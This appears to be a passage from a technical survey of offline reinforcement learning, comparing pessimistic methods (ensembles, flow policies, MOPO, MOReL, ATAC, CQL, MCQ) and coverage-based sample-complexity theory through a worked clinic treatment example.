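Ensemble methods train N value networks from different random starting points. Their estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so using the lowest estimate penalizes actions with little data. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate would be on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two networks, 1.54 with ten and about 2.5 with 100.

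The networks' errors are not independent. If all the networks overestimate in the same direction, the minimum of their estimates rises in that direction too. A method called EDAC therefore penalizes pairs of networks whose estimates slope the same way when the action changes. This slows training. In Jackson and colleagues' implementations, EDAC took 20.8 minutes to train on one log, compared with 7.7 for a plain ensemble and 3.1 for TD3+BC.

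Disagreement between networks can also fail to reflect ordinary sampling error. If ten networks all fit the clinic's data exactly, each would value C at 0.9, so the minimum would also be 0.9. They would disagree only if each trained on a different resample of the patients.

### Flow and diffusion policies

Many of the strongest recent methods address the problem of averaging two tested actions, such as doses of 10 mg and 30 mg, into an untested one of 20 mg. A diffusion or flow policy starts from random noise and transforms it step by step into an action, so it can produce either tested dose without producing the average. Improving such a policy with Q is difficult because the training signal has to pass backward through every step, which is slow and often unstable.

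*Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) avoids this by training the flow only to imitate the data. A second policy turns noise into an action in one step. It is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, with a penalty on the squared distance from the action the flow produces from the same noise. If the flow turns a noise sample into 10 mg, the penalty keeps the second policy near 10 mg for that sample, and likewise for 30 mg. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen, 2025) instead trains a single policy to go from noise to an action in one step.

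Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, keep the multi-step flow. Their method, QAM, measures how Q changes with the finished action and passes this signal back through the fixed imitation flow, which is more stable than passing it through the flow in training. If training converges, the result is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_b(a \mid s)\,e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$$

which is the same weighting of the behavior policy that IQL uses. QAM therefore struggles when the best action is very rare in the log. It is also only as good as the learned Q, so convergence does not guarantee an improvement on the baseline.

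Li and Levine tested QAM on 50 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated navigation and object manipulation. QAM averaged 44 and its best variant 46, compared with 40 for ReBRAC and 36 for flow Q-learning. An older approach that has the same ideal policy but only weights logged actions scored 8. Since they gave the methods the same kind of ten-network pessimistic target, that gap probably comes from how well each method trains its policy rather than from how cautious it is.

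Scores have risen quickly since then. *Q-Flow* (2026) reports scoring 2.7 points higher than the best QAM variant, and *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 68 on six OGBench tasks, compared with 47 for flow Q-learning. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) reports an average success rate of 53% before any online training.

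*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026), a descendant of TD3+BC, has the largest reported lead, averaging 74.8 on 50 OGBench tasks compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. Its policy is a reversible flow that generates an action in one pass and gives the exact probability of any logged action. The imitation term raises this probability during training. To choose an action, the policy draws 32 candidates, adjusts each toward a higher Q-value, and picks the one whose lowest estimate from four value networks is highest.

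That 74.8 is not comparable with QAM's 46. Li and Levine's tasks include moving three and four cubes, where no method scored above 19, while Tarasov and Katzschmann's main comparison uses at most two. Tarasov and Katzschmann also searched about 600 configurations on six tasks and then tried 16 settings of the imitation terms. Someone with only a log could check far fewer.

### Penalizing an uncertain model

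A learner can also fit a model of the environment and practice in it. Unless something discourages it, the policy will exploit the model's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues' *MOPO* (2020) trains several models and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

In practice the uncertainty u(s,a) is the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts.

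Write ρ̃(π) for a policy's penalized return in the model and U(π) for the total discounted uncertainty it meets there. If the penalty is always large enough to cover the model's error, then ρ(π) − 2λU(π) ≤ ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π). The chosen policy π̂ has the highest penalized return, so for any other policy π,

$$\rho(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde\rho(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi) - 2\lambda\,U(\pi)$$

MOPO can therefore fall below the baseline by at most 2λU(π_b), which is small if the log covers the baseline's behavior well. But nothing guarantees that the networks' uncertainty estimates are as large as the true error. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the log contains it.

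Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues' *MOReL* (2020) moves a simulated episode to a permanent halt state, with a large negative reward, if two models' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold. The learner therefore avoids unfamiliar actions even if they worked well for the baseline, whereas SPIBB would fall back on the baseline. Kidambi and colleagues bound how far MOReL can fall short of the best policy, and prove that no offline method can improve on this bound in the worst case.

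Jackson and colleagues found that, outside simulated locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and a related method never ranked higher than sixth of ten and never beat plain imitation. When they combined MOPO's model with ReBRAC's policy training, the combination beat the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. The poor results therefore don't come from the uncertainty penalty alone.

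### Pessimism about the difference from the baseline

MOPO and MOReL judge each policy by a low estimate of its own return, so they can underrate the baseline too. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this absolute pessimism. Their method, ATAC, uses *relative pessimism*, which takes a low estimate of the new policy's gain over the behavior policy. Petrik and colleagues similarly compared two policies within the same environment, but ATAC compares them under the same value function, which a neural network can represent.

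Let f be a candidate value function and f(s,π) its average over the actions that π would take in state s. The apparent gain of π under f is

$$G(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big]$$

ATAC then solves a two-level problem:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi G(\pi,f^\pi), \qquad f^\pi \in \arg\min_f\big[\,G(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)\,\big]$$

Here 𝓔 is the average squared error in the Bellman equation on the logged data, and β is a nonnegative weight, not the behavior policy. For each policy π, the critic f^π gives the lowest estimate of the gain that doesn't conflict too much with the logged data. ATAC picks the policy for which this estimate is highest.

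The no-worse guarantee follows from an identity called the performance difference lemma:

$$\rho(\pi)-\rho(\pi_b) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,G(\pi,Q^\pi)$$

Taking one logged action and then following π lowers the expected return by Q^π(s,π) − Q^π(s,a) compared with following π immediately. Summing these differences along the behavior policy's path gives the difference in return between the two policies. The true Q^π has no Bellman error, so if it is among the candidates, the critic's minimum cannot be higher than G(π,Q^π). The score G(π,f^π) is therefore at most 1−γ times the true gain.

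Imitation always scores zero. If π is the behavior policy, f(s,π) and f(s,a) have the same average for every f, because the logged actions came from that policy. The best policy must score at least as well as imitation, so its true gain is at least zero. This argument doesn't depend on the value of β, so the guarantee holds over a wide range of settings.

The clinic example shows how β works. In a one-step problem, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1, the critic values each treatment at

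$$f^\pi(a) = \hat q(a) - \frac{\pi(a)-\pi_b(a)}{2\beta\,\pi_b(a)}$$

where q̂ is the observed success rate. It lowers the value of treatments that π uses more than the baseline did, and lowers rare ones most. With β = 100, a policy of giving everyone C cuts C's value from 0.90 to 0.405 and scores −0.21, so copying the old policy would be better. The best policy for each β is:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
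| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| 100 | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| 500 or more | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At zero, ATAC ignores the rewards and imitates. Under absolute pessimism, the critic could then assign every policy the lowest possible value, leaving no basis for choosing. At 500, ATAC becomes the naive learner, because the argument treats the observed rates as exact. For N logged steps, Cheng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the return falls below the behavior policy's by at most a constant times

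$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\, d}{(1-\gamma)N}$$

plus an error from solving the problem imperfectly. Here d measures the complexity of the candidate policies and value functions and includes the failure probability. The second term limits how large β can safely be, but it shrinks as data accumulate. The unspecified constant means that a clinic could not turn this into a numerical tolerance.

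The guarantee depends on four main assumptions. The candidate value functions must include the true Q^π for every candidate policy, and the candidate policies must include the behavior policy. The logged steps must be independent samples of what the behavior policy does. The learner must also come close to solving the two-level problem. Cheng and colleagues know a provably efficient way to do this only with linear value functions and a simple class of policies. The practical version uses neural networks, with the critic learning a thousand times faster than the policy, and does not have the formal guarantee.

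ATAC still did well on most D4RL logs. On mixed-quality data from a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 92.5, compared with 14.8 for the behavior policy, 89.8 for a version of ATAC with absolute pessimism, 73.9 for IQL and 25.2 for TD3+BC. On a Hopper log, ATAC beat the behavior policy for β between 0.01 and 10, while absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range. Cheng and colleagues chose β for each log by testing in the simulator. They suggest starting at zero and raising β until performance drops, but detecting the drop requires deploying the worse policy.

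On the logs of human demonstrations and the logs partly cloned from them, ATAC did worse than the behavior policy at every β. In a pen-turning task, the humans scored 207.8, ATAC 53.1 and plain imitation 34.4. None of the other methods beat the behavior policy on these logs either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on earlier events missing from the recorded state, so no candidate policy could reproduce them. If so, ATAC could not fall back on imitating the behavior policy, and its guarantee does not apply. Logs of physicians' decisions could have the same problem if the physicians remembered patient history that the recorded state leaves out.

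The table compares the methods. Cheng and colleagues point out that BCQ's guarantee for small finite problems does not apply to its neural-network version.

| Method | Where the caution enters | Main setting | Formal no-worse guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Candidates come from a model of the log | Number of candidates | Only in small finite problems |
| TD3+BC, ReBRAC | Imitation penalty | Weight of the penalty | None |
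| IQL | Values learned only from logged actions | Expectile τ | None for a finite log |
| Ensembles | Lowest of several value estimates | Number of networks | None |
| Flow Q-learning | Distance from an imitation flow | Weight of the penalty | None |
| QAM | Reweighted behavior policy, pessimistic target | Weight α on Q | None |
| MOPO | Penalty on the reward | Penalty weight λ | Within 2λU(π_b), if the penalty covers the model's error |
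| MOReL | Halt state with a low reward | Disagreement threshold | Bounds the shortfall from the best policy instead |
| ATAC | Low estimate of the gain over the behavior policy | Bellman weight β | Yes, for a wide range of β, in the theoretical version |

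## Which data are enough: coverage and the theory of pessimism

The guarantees so far compare a new policy with the one already in use. A clinic may also want to know whether its records are enough to find the best policy available. That depends on *coverage*, which is how well the records represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit.

### Measuring coverage

The *concentrability coefficient* of a policy π is the largest ratio between its discounted share of steps on a state-action pair, d^π(s,a), and the pair's share of the log, d^D(s,a):

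$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

The coefficient equals 1 if the log matches the policy's behavior, and it is infinite if the policy would do something the log never contains. In the three-treatment example, it is 1.11 for "always A", 11.1 for "always B" and 100 for "always C". With a single decision, these are also the largest importance weights, but unlike the weights, the coefficient doesn't multiply over many steps.

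Older theory required the largest coefficient of any policy, C = max_π C^π, to be finite. In the clinic it is 100. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses only the coefficient of the best policy, C*. If the clinic also stocked a fourth treatment that it had never given, the largest coefficient would be infinite, but C* would still be 11.1 if B were the best of the four. If the fourth treatment were the best, no method could learn this from the log, because the log would be the same whether that treatment cured everyone or no one.

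Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, rank the common coverage assumptions. The strongest is that every reachable state-action pair has some minimum probability of appearing in the log. The weakest is that the log covers the pairs that one optimal policy visits. They consider this arguably the minimum needed to learn the optimal value accurately. A user can't check the weakest assumption from the log, because it depends on which policy is best. In the clinic example, a user can't tell from the records whether C* is 1.11, 11.1 or 100.

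### Choosing by the lower bound

The naive learner can fail even when the data cover the best action well. In a version of an example by Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best treatment always earns 0.5, and the clinic gave it to 910 of 1,000 patients. The clinic tried 90 other treatments once each, and each earns 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. C* is only 1.1, but at least one of the 90 almost certainly succeeded on its only patient, so the naive learner picks one that did and gives up half the expected reward. A longer log doesn't help if it also contains more treatments tried only once.

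The pessimistic rule picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, r̂(a) − b(a), where r̂ is the observed average. With Hoeffding's inequality and N(a) records of an action, the penalty is

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_a)}{2N(a)}}$$

where δ_a is the chance of error allowed for that action's bound. The clinic can allow 5% for each treatment, or share 5% equally among the three.

| Treatment | Observed rate | Lower bound, 5% error each | Lower bound, 5% shared |
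|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.559 | **0.552** |
| B | 0.70 | **0.571** | 0.549 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.513 | 0.448 |

If each bound has a 5% chance of error, the rule picks B, but the chance that at least one of the three bounds is wrong may be as high as 15%. If the three bounds share the 5%, the rule picks A. The confidence level therefore determines which treatment the clinic gives. The rule picks C if δ_a is above about 16.5%, B if it is between 2.1% and 16.5%, and A if it is below 2.1%. When δ_a is close enough to zero, the rule always picks the action with the most records.

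Giving everyone A would be a poor result for a cautious method, since A's observed rate of 0.60 is below the baseline's 0.612. The rule considered only the three pure treatments, although all 1,000 patients provide evidence about the baseline mixture. If the clinic adds the baseline as a fourth candidate and splits the 5% four ways, the baseline's lower bound is 0.565, the highest of the four, and the clinic keeps its current policy. Relative pessimism, as in ATAC, builds this comparison with the baseline into training.

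The rule's loss depends only on the data for the best action a*. Write r(a) for an action's true expected reward and â for the action chosen. If every estimate is within b(a) of the truth, then

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \le r(a^*) - \big[\hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a)\big] \le r(a^*) - \big[\hat r(a^*) - b(a^*)\big] \le 2b(a^*)$$

The proof follows the same steps as the proof of MOPO's bound, with lower confidence bounds in place of penalized returns. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this short proof in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and believe the result was already folklore.

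Errors must be bounded in both directions, so for three treatments and a total error probability of 5%, the logarithm becomes ln(6/0.05). The chosen treatment then falls short of the best by at most 0.10 if A is best, 0.33 if B is, and 0.98 if C is. The best action has about N/C* of the N records, so the bound grows with the square root of C*/N.

### Many decisions

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to episodes of H steps. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backward. At each step h it does three things:

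1. For every state-action pair, it uses the log to estimate the average reward plus the value already computed for the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s,a). With probability at least 1−δ, the penalties must be at least as large as the estimation errors at all pairs and steps.
3. In each state it takes the action with the highest result, Q̂_h(s,a), and uses that result as the state's value for step h−1.

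The method also keeps the estimates within the range of possible returns.

To see what the penalty does, let ι_h(s,a) be the true average of the reward plus the estimated next value, minus Q̂_h(s,a). It is positive when the learner undervalues an action. Jin and colleagues show that the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by exactly

$$-\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_a \hat Q_h(s_h,a)\big(\pi^*(a \mid s_h) - \hat\pi(a \mid s_h)\big)\Big]$$

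The last sum is never positive, because π̂ takes the action with the highest Q̂. The sum over π̂'s own path is the main risk for a naive learner, because such a learner tends to pick overestimated actions. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*. The penalty makes every ι_h zero or positive, so this sum can no longer add to the loss.

That leaves the best policy's path. The estimate there may be too low by up to Γ from sampling error, and by another Γ from the penalty. Hence, with probability at least 1−δ,

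$$\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

In the two-visit version of the example, with the lower bounds at 5% each, a referral is worth at most 0.571, so the learner chooses the immediate treatment that works 80% of the time.

As with MOPO, the argument also works with the baseline as the comparison policy, and the penalties are small if the baseline produced the log. For the clinic's single decision, the resulting bound guarantees a drop of at most 0.13 below the baseline, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

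### How many records

For a finite problem with S states and N logged steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Li, Shi and colleagues improved the dependence on the horizon. To come within ε of the best return, their method needs

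$$N \approx \frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms, and they prove that no method can need less in the worst case.

Doubling either C* or the number of states doubles the data required, and halving ε quadruples it. The number of actions appears only inside the logarithm, because C* already reflects how thinly the data are spread across actions. For example, if a dataset has a single state and its records are divided equally among ten actions, C* is 10.

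Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from 10 steps to 100 and multiplies the data requirement by 1,000, compared with 100,000 under the earlier bound. Part of this increase arises because the largest possible return also grows tenfold, so the same absolute error is a smaller fraction of it. If the clinic measures the error as a fraction of that return, the requirement grows only tenfold.

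For episodes of H steps, where the environment may behave differently at each step, the minimum is about H⁴SC*/ε² logged steps. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a pessimistic method that learns values directly, without first fitting a model of the environment. The last column below gives an example for H = 20 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

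| Method | Logged steps needed | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Q-learning (Shi and colleagues) | H⁶SC*/ε² | 400 |
| The same with variance reduction | H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε | 21 |
| Pessimistic value iteration (Li and colleagues) | H⁴SC*/ε² | 1 |

Variance reduction lowers the noise in each update by using a reference estimate of the values. The method reaches the optimal rate only when ε is at most about 1/H, which in practice requires very large logs. Li and colleagues removed this restriction without variance reduction, by using a penalty based on the observed variance of the next state's value instead of that value's full range.

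The difference resembles that between Hoeffding's bound and Maurer and Pontil's. A penalty based on the range allows for an uncertainty of up to H at each of the H steps. But the variances at successive steps add up to the variance of the whole return, which is at most H², so they can't all be large, and a penalty based on them saves one factor of H.

These formulas describe how the requirement grows, and they are not a way to calculate how many patients a study needs. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' proof for problems with several kinds of patient, the penalty is

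$$b(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2000\,\ln(2S|A|/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}$$

With two kinds of patient, three treatments and δ = 0.05, a treatment would need about 11,000 records for one kind of patient before its penalty dropped below 1, the largest possible reward.

C* can also exaggerate the difficulty, because it is a maximum. Yin and Wang's bound instead weights each pair by how often the best policy visits it. For n episodes, the loss is roughly

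$$\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(r_h + V^*_{h+1}(s')\big)}{n\,d_h^{D}(s,a)}}$$

where V* is the value under the best policy. Suppose one decision involves two kinds of patient, and the rare kind makes up 1% of patients but only 0.01% of the log. C* is then 100. If the outcomes vary equally for both, the weighted sum is about seven times smaller than a bound using √(SC*), so the data requirement is about 50 times smaller. If every action has a predictable result, the variance is zero and the remaining error shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Yin and Wang note that offline methods often do far better in practice than worst-case bounds indicate, and differences like these may be part of the reason.

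### Logs from near-experts

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in problems with a single state, imitation, which here means picking the most common action in the log, can beat pessimism. If the best action makes up more than half the log, so that C* is below 2, the probability that imitation fails shrinks exponentially as the log grows. But if the best action is less common than that, imitation can fail however long the log is. No single setting of the pessimistic rule gives the best rate in both cases.

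With several states, imitation loses this advantage. Suppose physicians usually choose the worse of two treatments for a tenth of patients, and choose correctly for everyone else. C* can still be about 1.1, yet copying the most common choice repeats the mistake forever. For single decisions with S kinds of patient, the pessimistic rule's expected loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

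and no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithms. For a purely expert log, C* is 1 and only S/N remains. That term covers the kinds of patient for whom the log contains no example of the right choice. The learner doesn't need to know C* or be told whether the log came from experts.

### Sharing data between similar states

In problems where states rarely repeat, the learner has to assume that records of some situations are informative about others. Jin and colleagues analyze the *linear MDP*, in which both the rewards and the next-state probabilities are linear functions of known features φ(s,a). The penalty is then

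$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top$$

where the sum runs over the log's records at step h and β sets the scale. With one feature for each state-action pair, it reduces to a penalty of β/√(N+1).

With shared features, an action can have a small penalty even if nobody has tried it. Suppose the features are a constant and the dose, and the log contains 50 patients on 10 mg and 50 on 30 mg. Leaving out the identity matrix I, the penalty is 0.14β for either of those doses, 0.10β for 20 mg and 0.81β for 100 mg. The penalty is therefore lower for 20 mg, which no patient received, than for the doses in the log. This is right if the drug's effect is linear in the dose, but may be badly wrong otherwise. Jin and colleagues prove that pessimism is optimal in the linear setting up to factors of the number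 of features and the horizon.

Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general approach, *Bellman-consistent pessimism*, which needs no penalty for individual actions. For each policy, it computes the value-function lower bound described earlier from all the candidate functions that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the log. It then chooses the policy with the highest bound. The candidates must include a good approximation to each policy's true value function. They must also satisfy *completeness*: applying the Bellman update to any candidate must give, at least approximately, another candidate.

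That extra condition is hard to satisfy, because adding a missing function to the class may create new functions that the class must also contain. But good coverage and a class that contains the true values are not enough on their own. Wang, Foster and Kakade showed in 2020 that even if every policy's value is linear in known features and the log covers all feature directions, the amount of data required can grow exponentially with episode length.

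A simplified version of the construction has four ordinary states at each step and one extra state that the log never visits. The ordinary states' features point in four separate directions, and the extra state's features are half their sum. If each ordinary state has value v, the extra state has value 2v. Each ordinary state leads to the next step's extra state, so its value is twice that of an ordinary state one step later. The extra states' own rewards account for the difference, but the log does not contain them.

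So values double with each step back from the end. Over 20 steps, an average final reward of one millionth becomes a value of about 1. If the individual final rewards are +1 or −1, distinguishing that average from zero takes about a trillion records. This doubling can't happen in a linear MDP, because the extra state's next-state probabilities would have to add up to 2.

The log in this example covers every feature direction but not every state. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed that the difficulty can remain even when the log covers the states and actions. The data needed can grow with the number of states, even if the concentrability coefficient is small for all policies and the function class contains the true values. Using a neural network large enough to represent the right answer therefore doesn't guarantee reliable learning from a log with good coverage.

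Coverage is also a problem when developers train a language model on people's logged choices between pairs of answers from an earlier model. Each complete answer is one action, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If the new model makes each of 200 fragments 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. Song, Swamy and colleagues showed in 2024 that direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the comparisons without generating new answers, needs coverage of all possible answers to guarantee the best policy. Methods that also sample from the model during training can succeed with narrower coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues then proposed a version of direct preference optimization with a stronger penalty for moving toward answers that the original model rarely gave, and proved a guarantee that depends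 on how well the data cover a single policy. In 2025, Huang, Block and colleagues proved that when a model generates many answers and the one with the highest estimated reward is kept, generating too many can make the final answer worse. They also proved that a pessimistic selection rule avoids this.

### Is pessimism really the best rule?

Xiao and colleagues dispute the common claim that pessimism is the optimal choice. They consider a single decision among k actions, with n_i records of action i, and rules that pick the action with the highest

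$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where μ̂_i is the observed average. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the naive learner, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favors actions with few records. They prove that all of these have the best possible worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. The action with the fewest records limits them all. In the clinic, C may be much better than A or much worse, and ten patients can't rule out either.

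This is consistent with the example of 90 rarely tried treatments, where the naive learner fails and pessimism succeeds, because the two analyses take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems where the log covers the best action well. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each action and allow any action to be the best, including the one with the fewest records.

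They also prove that no rule can be close to the best in every individual problem. Suppose two treatments have 100 records each, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference between the treatments is 0.3. Picking the treatment with the higher average is wrong 1.7% of the time, whichever treatment is better. A rule that picks the first treatment unless the second leads by 0.2 is wrong only 0.02% of the time when the first is better, but 24% of the time when the second is. Both rules are reasonable in the worst-case sense, but neither is best in both situations.

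Pessimism does well when at least one good action has many records, and optimism does well when the bad actions do, because the learner can then rule them out and choose among the rest. Xiao and colleagues compared their upper bounds on the loss of each method for k actions, of which a random m have unlimited data and the others have one record each. Pessimism has the smaller upper bound unless the m well-documented actions are exactly the m worst. That exception occurs half the time with two actions and m = 1, but only once in 252 cases with ten actions and m = 5. In their simulations, pessimism also had the smaller actual loss on a growing share of problems as the number of actions increased.

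Pessimism probably has a further advantage on real logs, because physicians don't choose treatments at random and are unlikely to have tried all the bad ones extensively while neglecting the good ones. This argument is weaker for a new treatment that physicians have barely used.

Xiao and colleagues also offer a formal justification for pessimism. They divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the naive and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. Jin and colleagues' optimality result similarly divides the loss by the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Both measures give losses less weight when the data contain little evidence about the best action. Someone searching for a breakthrough treatment might reasonably reject that weighting, and Xiao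 and colleagues present their result as a characterization of pessimism rather than proof that everyone should use it.

For a clinic that mainly wants to avoid doing worse than it does now, the more relevant comparison is with its current treatment. Suppose that is A for almost everyone. If we use only the record counts and the two-sided 95% bounds, the pessimistic rule can fall at most 0.10 below A, because its loss depends on A's 900 records. The naive learner could fall 0.54 below A and the optimistic rule 0.98, because their losses also depend on the treatment they pick, which may be C.

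## What caution costs in performance

Caution limits how much worse a new policy can perform than the old one, but it can also prevent improvement. A cautious method may reject every change, or underuse a good action that is rare in the logged data. It may also lower its value estimates so much that they no longer show which action is better.

### Rejecting every change

In the three-treatment example, High-Confidence Policy Improvement would not switch everyone to B. If B's observed success rate of 0.70 is its true rate, the clinic loses about 88 recoveries for every 1,000 patients it keeps on the old policy. Certifying B takes about 9,000 records, so the clinic would treat another 8,000 patients under the old policy and lose about 700 recoveries. Nobody would notice the loss, because the additional patients who didn't recover would look like ordinary treatment failures.

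A limit on harm can also reduce reward. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study methods that maximize reward while keeping expected harm below a limit. The usual approach penalizes harm and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. They note that this is unstable and can produce policies that earn almost no reward. For example, a robot can stay within a limit on collisions by standing still.

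### Holding back a rare treatment

With a threshold of 50, SPIBB keeps treatment C at 1% of patients and gives the rest B. If C's true success rate is 0.9, this policy cures about 702 of 1,000 patients, 198 fewer than the 900 who would be cured if everyone got C. If C's true rate is 0.6, the policy cures 699, which is 99 more than the 600 who would be cured if everyone got C.

Switching to C therefore gives better results on average if the chance that C's true success rate is 0.9 exceeds one third. Nine successes in ten patients are 9.6 times as likely at a true rate of 0.9 as at 0.6, so the chance passes one third if the clinic believed before seeing the data that at least 5% of such rare treatments were that good. This calculation ignores the clinic's wish to avoid a bad outcome, but it shows how optimistic a clinic must be before SPIBB's restriction lowers its expected results.

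The loss can also become permanent. A pessimistic rule that gives everyone A or B adds no patients on C to the log, so C's record stays at ten patients. SPIBB's policy still adds about ten patients on C for every 1,000 treated.

### Estimates that no longer rank the actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains a network to match the usual Bellman target y while lowering the values of actions that the new policy π prefers and raising those of logged actions. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its objective, which the learner minimizes:

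$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. In the clinic's one-step problem, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a) = \hat r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)} - 1\right)$$

where r̂ is the observed success rate. Suppose the policy is still untrained and uses each treatment a third of the time:

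| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.43 | −2.33 |
| 1 | 1.23 | −2.00 | −31.4 |

At α = 1, the order of the estimates depends only on how often the log contains each treatment. Even if B had cured all 90 of its patients, its estimate would be −1.70. As the policy moves toward A, the penalty on A grows and the others shrink. Training settles where all three estimates equal 0.612, the baseline's success rate. The policy then gives B to 9.8% of patients and C to 1.3%, compared with 9% and 1% under the baseline.

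Kim and Oh reduce the need for a large penalty by following the logged episodes for several steps before using the learner's own estimate. Their value estimates converge to those of a mixture of the behavior policy and the learned policy. In the two-visit version of the example, a referral is worth 0.756 under an even mixture, compared with Q-learning's estimate of 0.9. Because 0.756 is below the 80% success rate of immediate treatment, the learner avoids Q-learning's mistake without any penalty. However, the estimates are biased toward the behavior policy's values, which can hide a real improvement. Kim and Oh report that the method beats single-step methods on D4RL and works over a wide range of α, whereas CQL is very sensitive to α.

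### A milder penalty near the data

When a neural network estimates values, penalizing unlogged actions can also change the values of nearby actions. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such penalties make the value function drop sharply at the edge of the data, which hinders policy learning. Their method, MCQ, allows an unlogged action to have a high value, provided it is below that of the best action the log supports. In theory MCQ sets the value just below this maximum, but the practical algorithm draws ten actions from a generative model of the log and uses the highest of their values as the training target for the policy's own actions.

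If the clinic had a fourth treatment that nobody had received, its target would average about 0.68, just below B's 0.70. CQL could push the treatment's estimated value down without limit.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the exact version never does worse than the behavior policy. The proof assumes exact values and counts an action as supported if the behavior policy ever takes it, however few records exist. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect against choosing C, which the exact version would give to everyone. The practical version is more conservative because the training target also applies to supported actions that the policy selects. If it puts 95% of the training weight on logged data and the policy gives everyone C, C's estimate falls to about 0.70, level with B's.

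A second theorem bounds the overestimation when the generative model is imperfect. If the model's action probabilities are off by up to 1% in total and it draws ten actions, the overestimation can reach 18% of the largest possible return, so the paper's phrase "no erroneous overestimation" is too strong.

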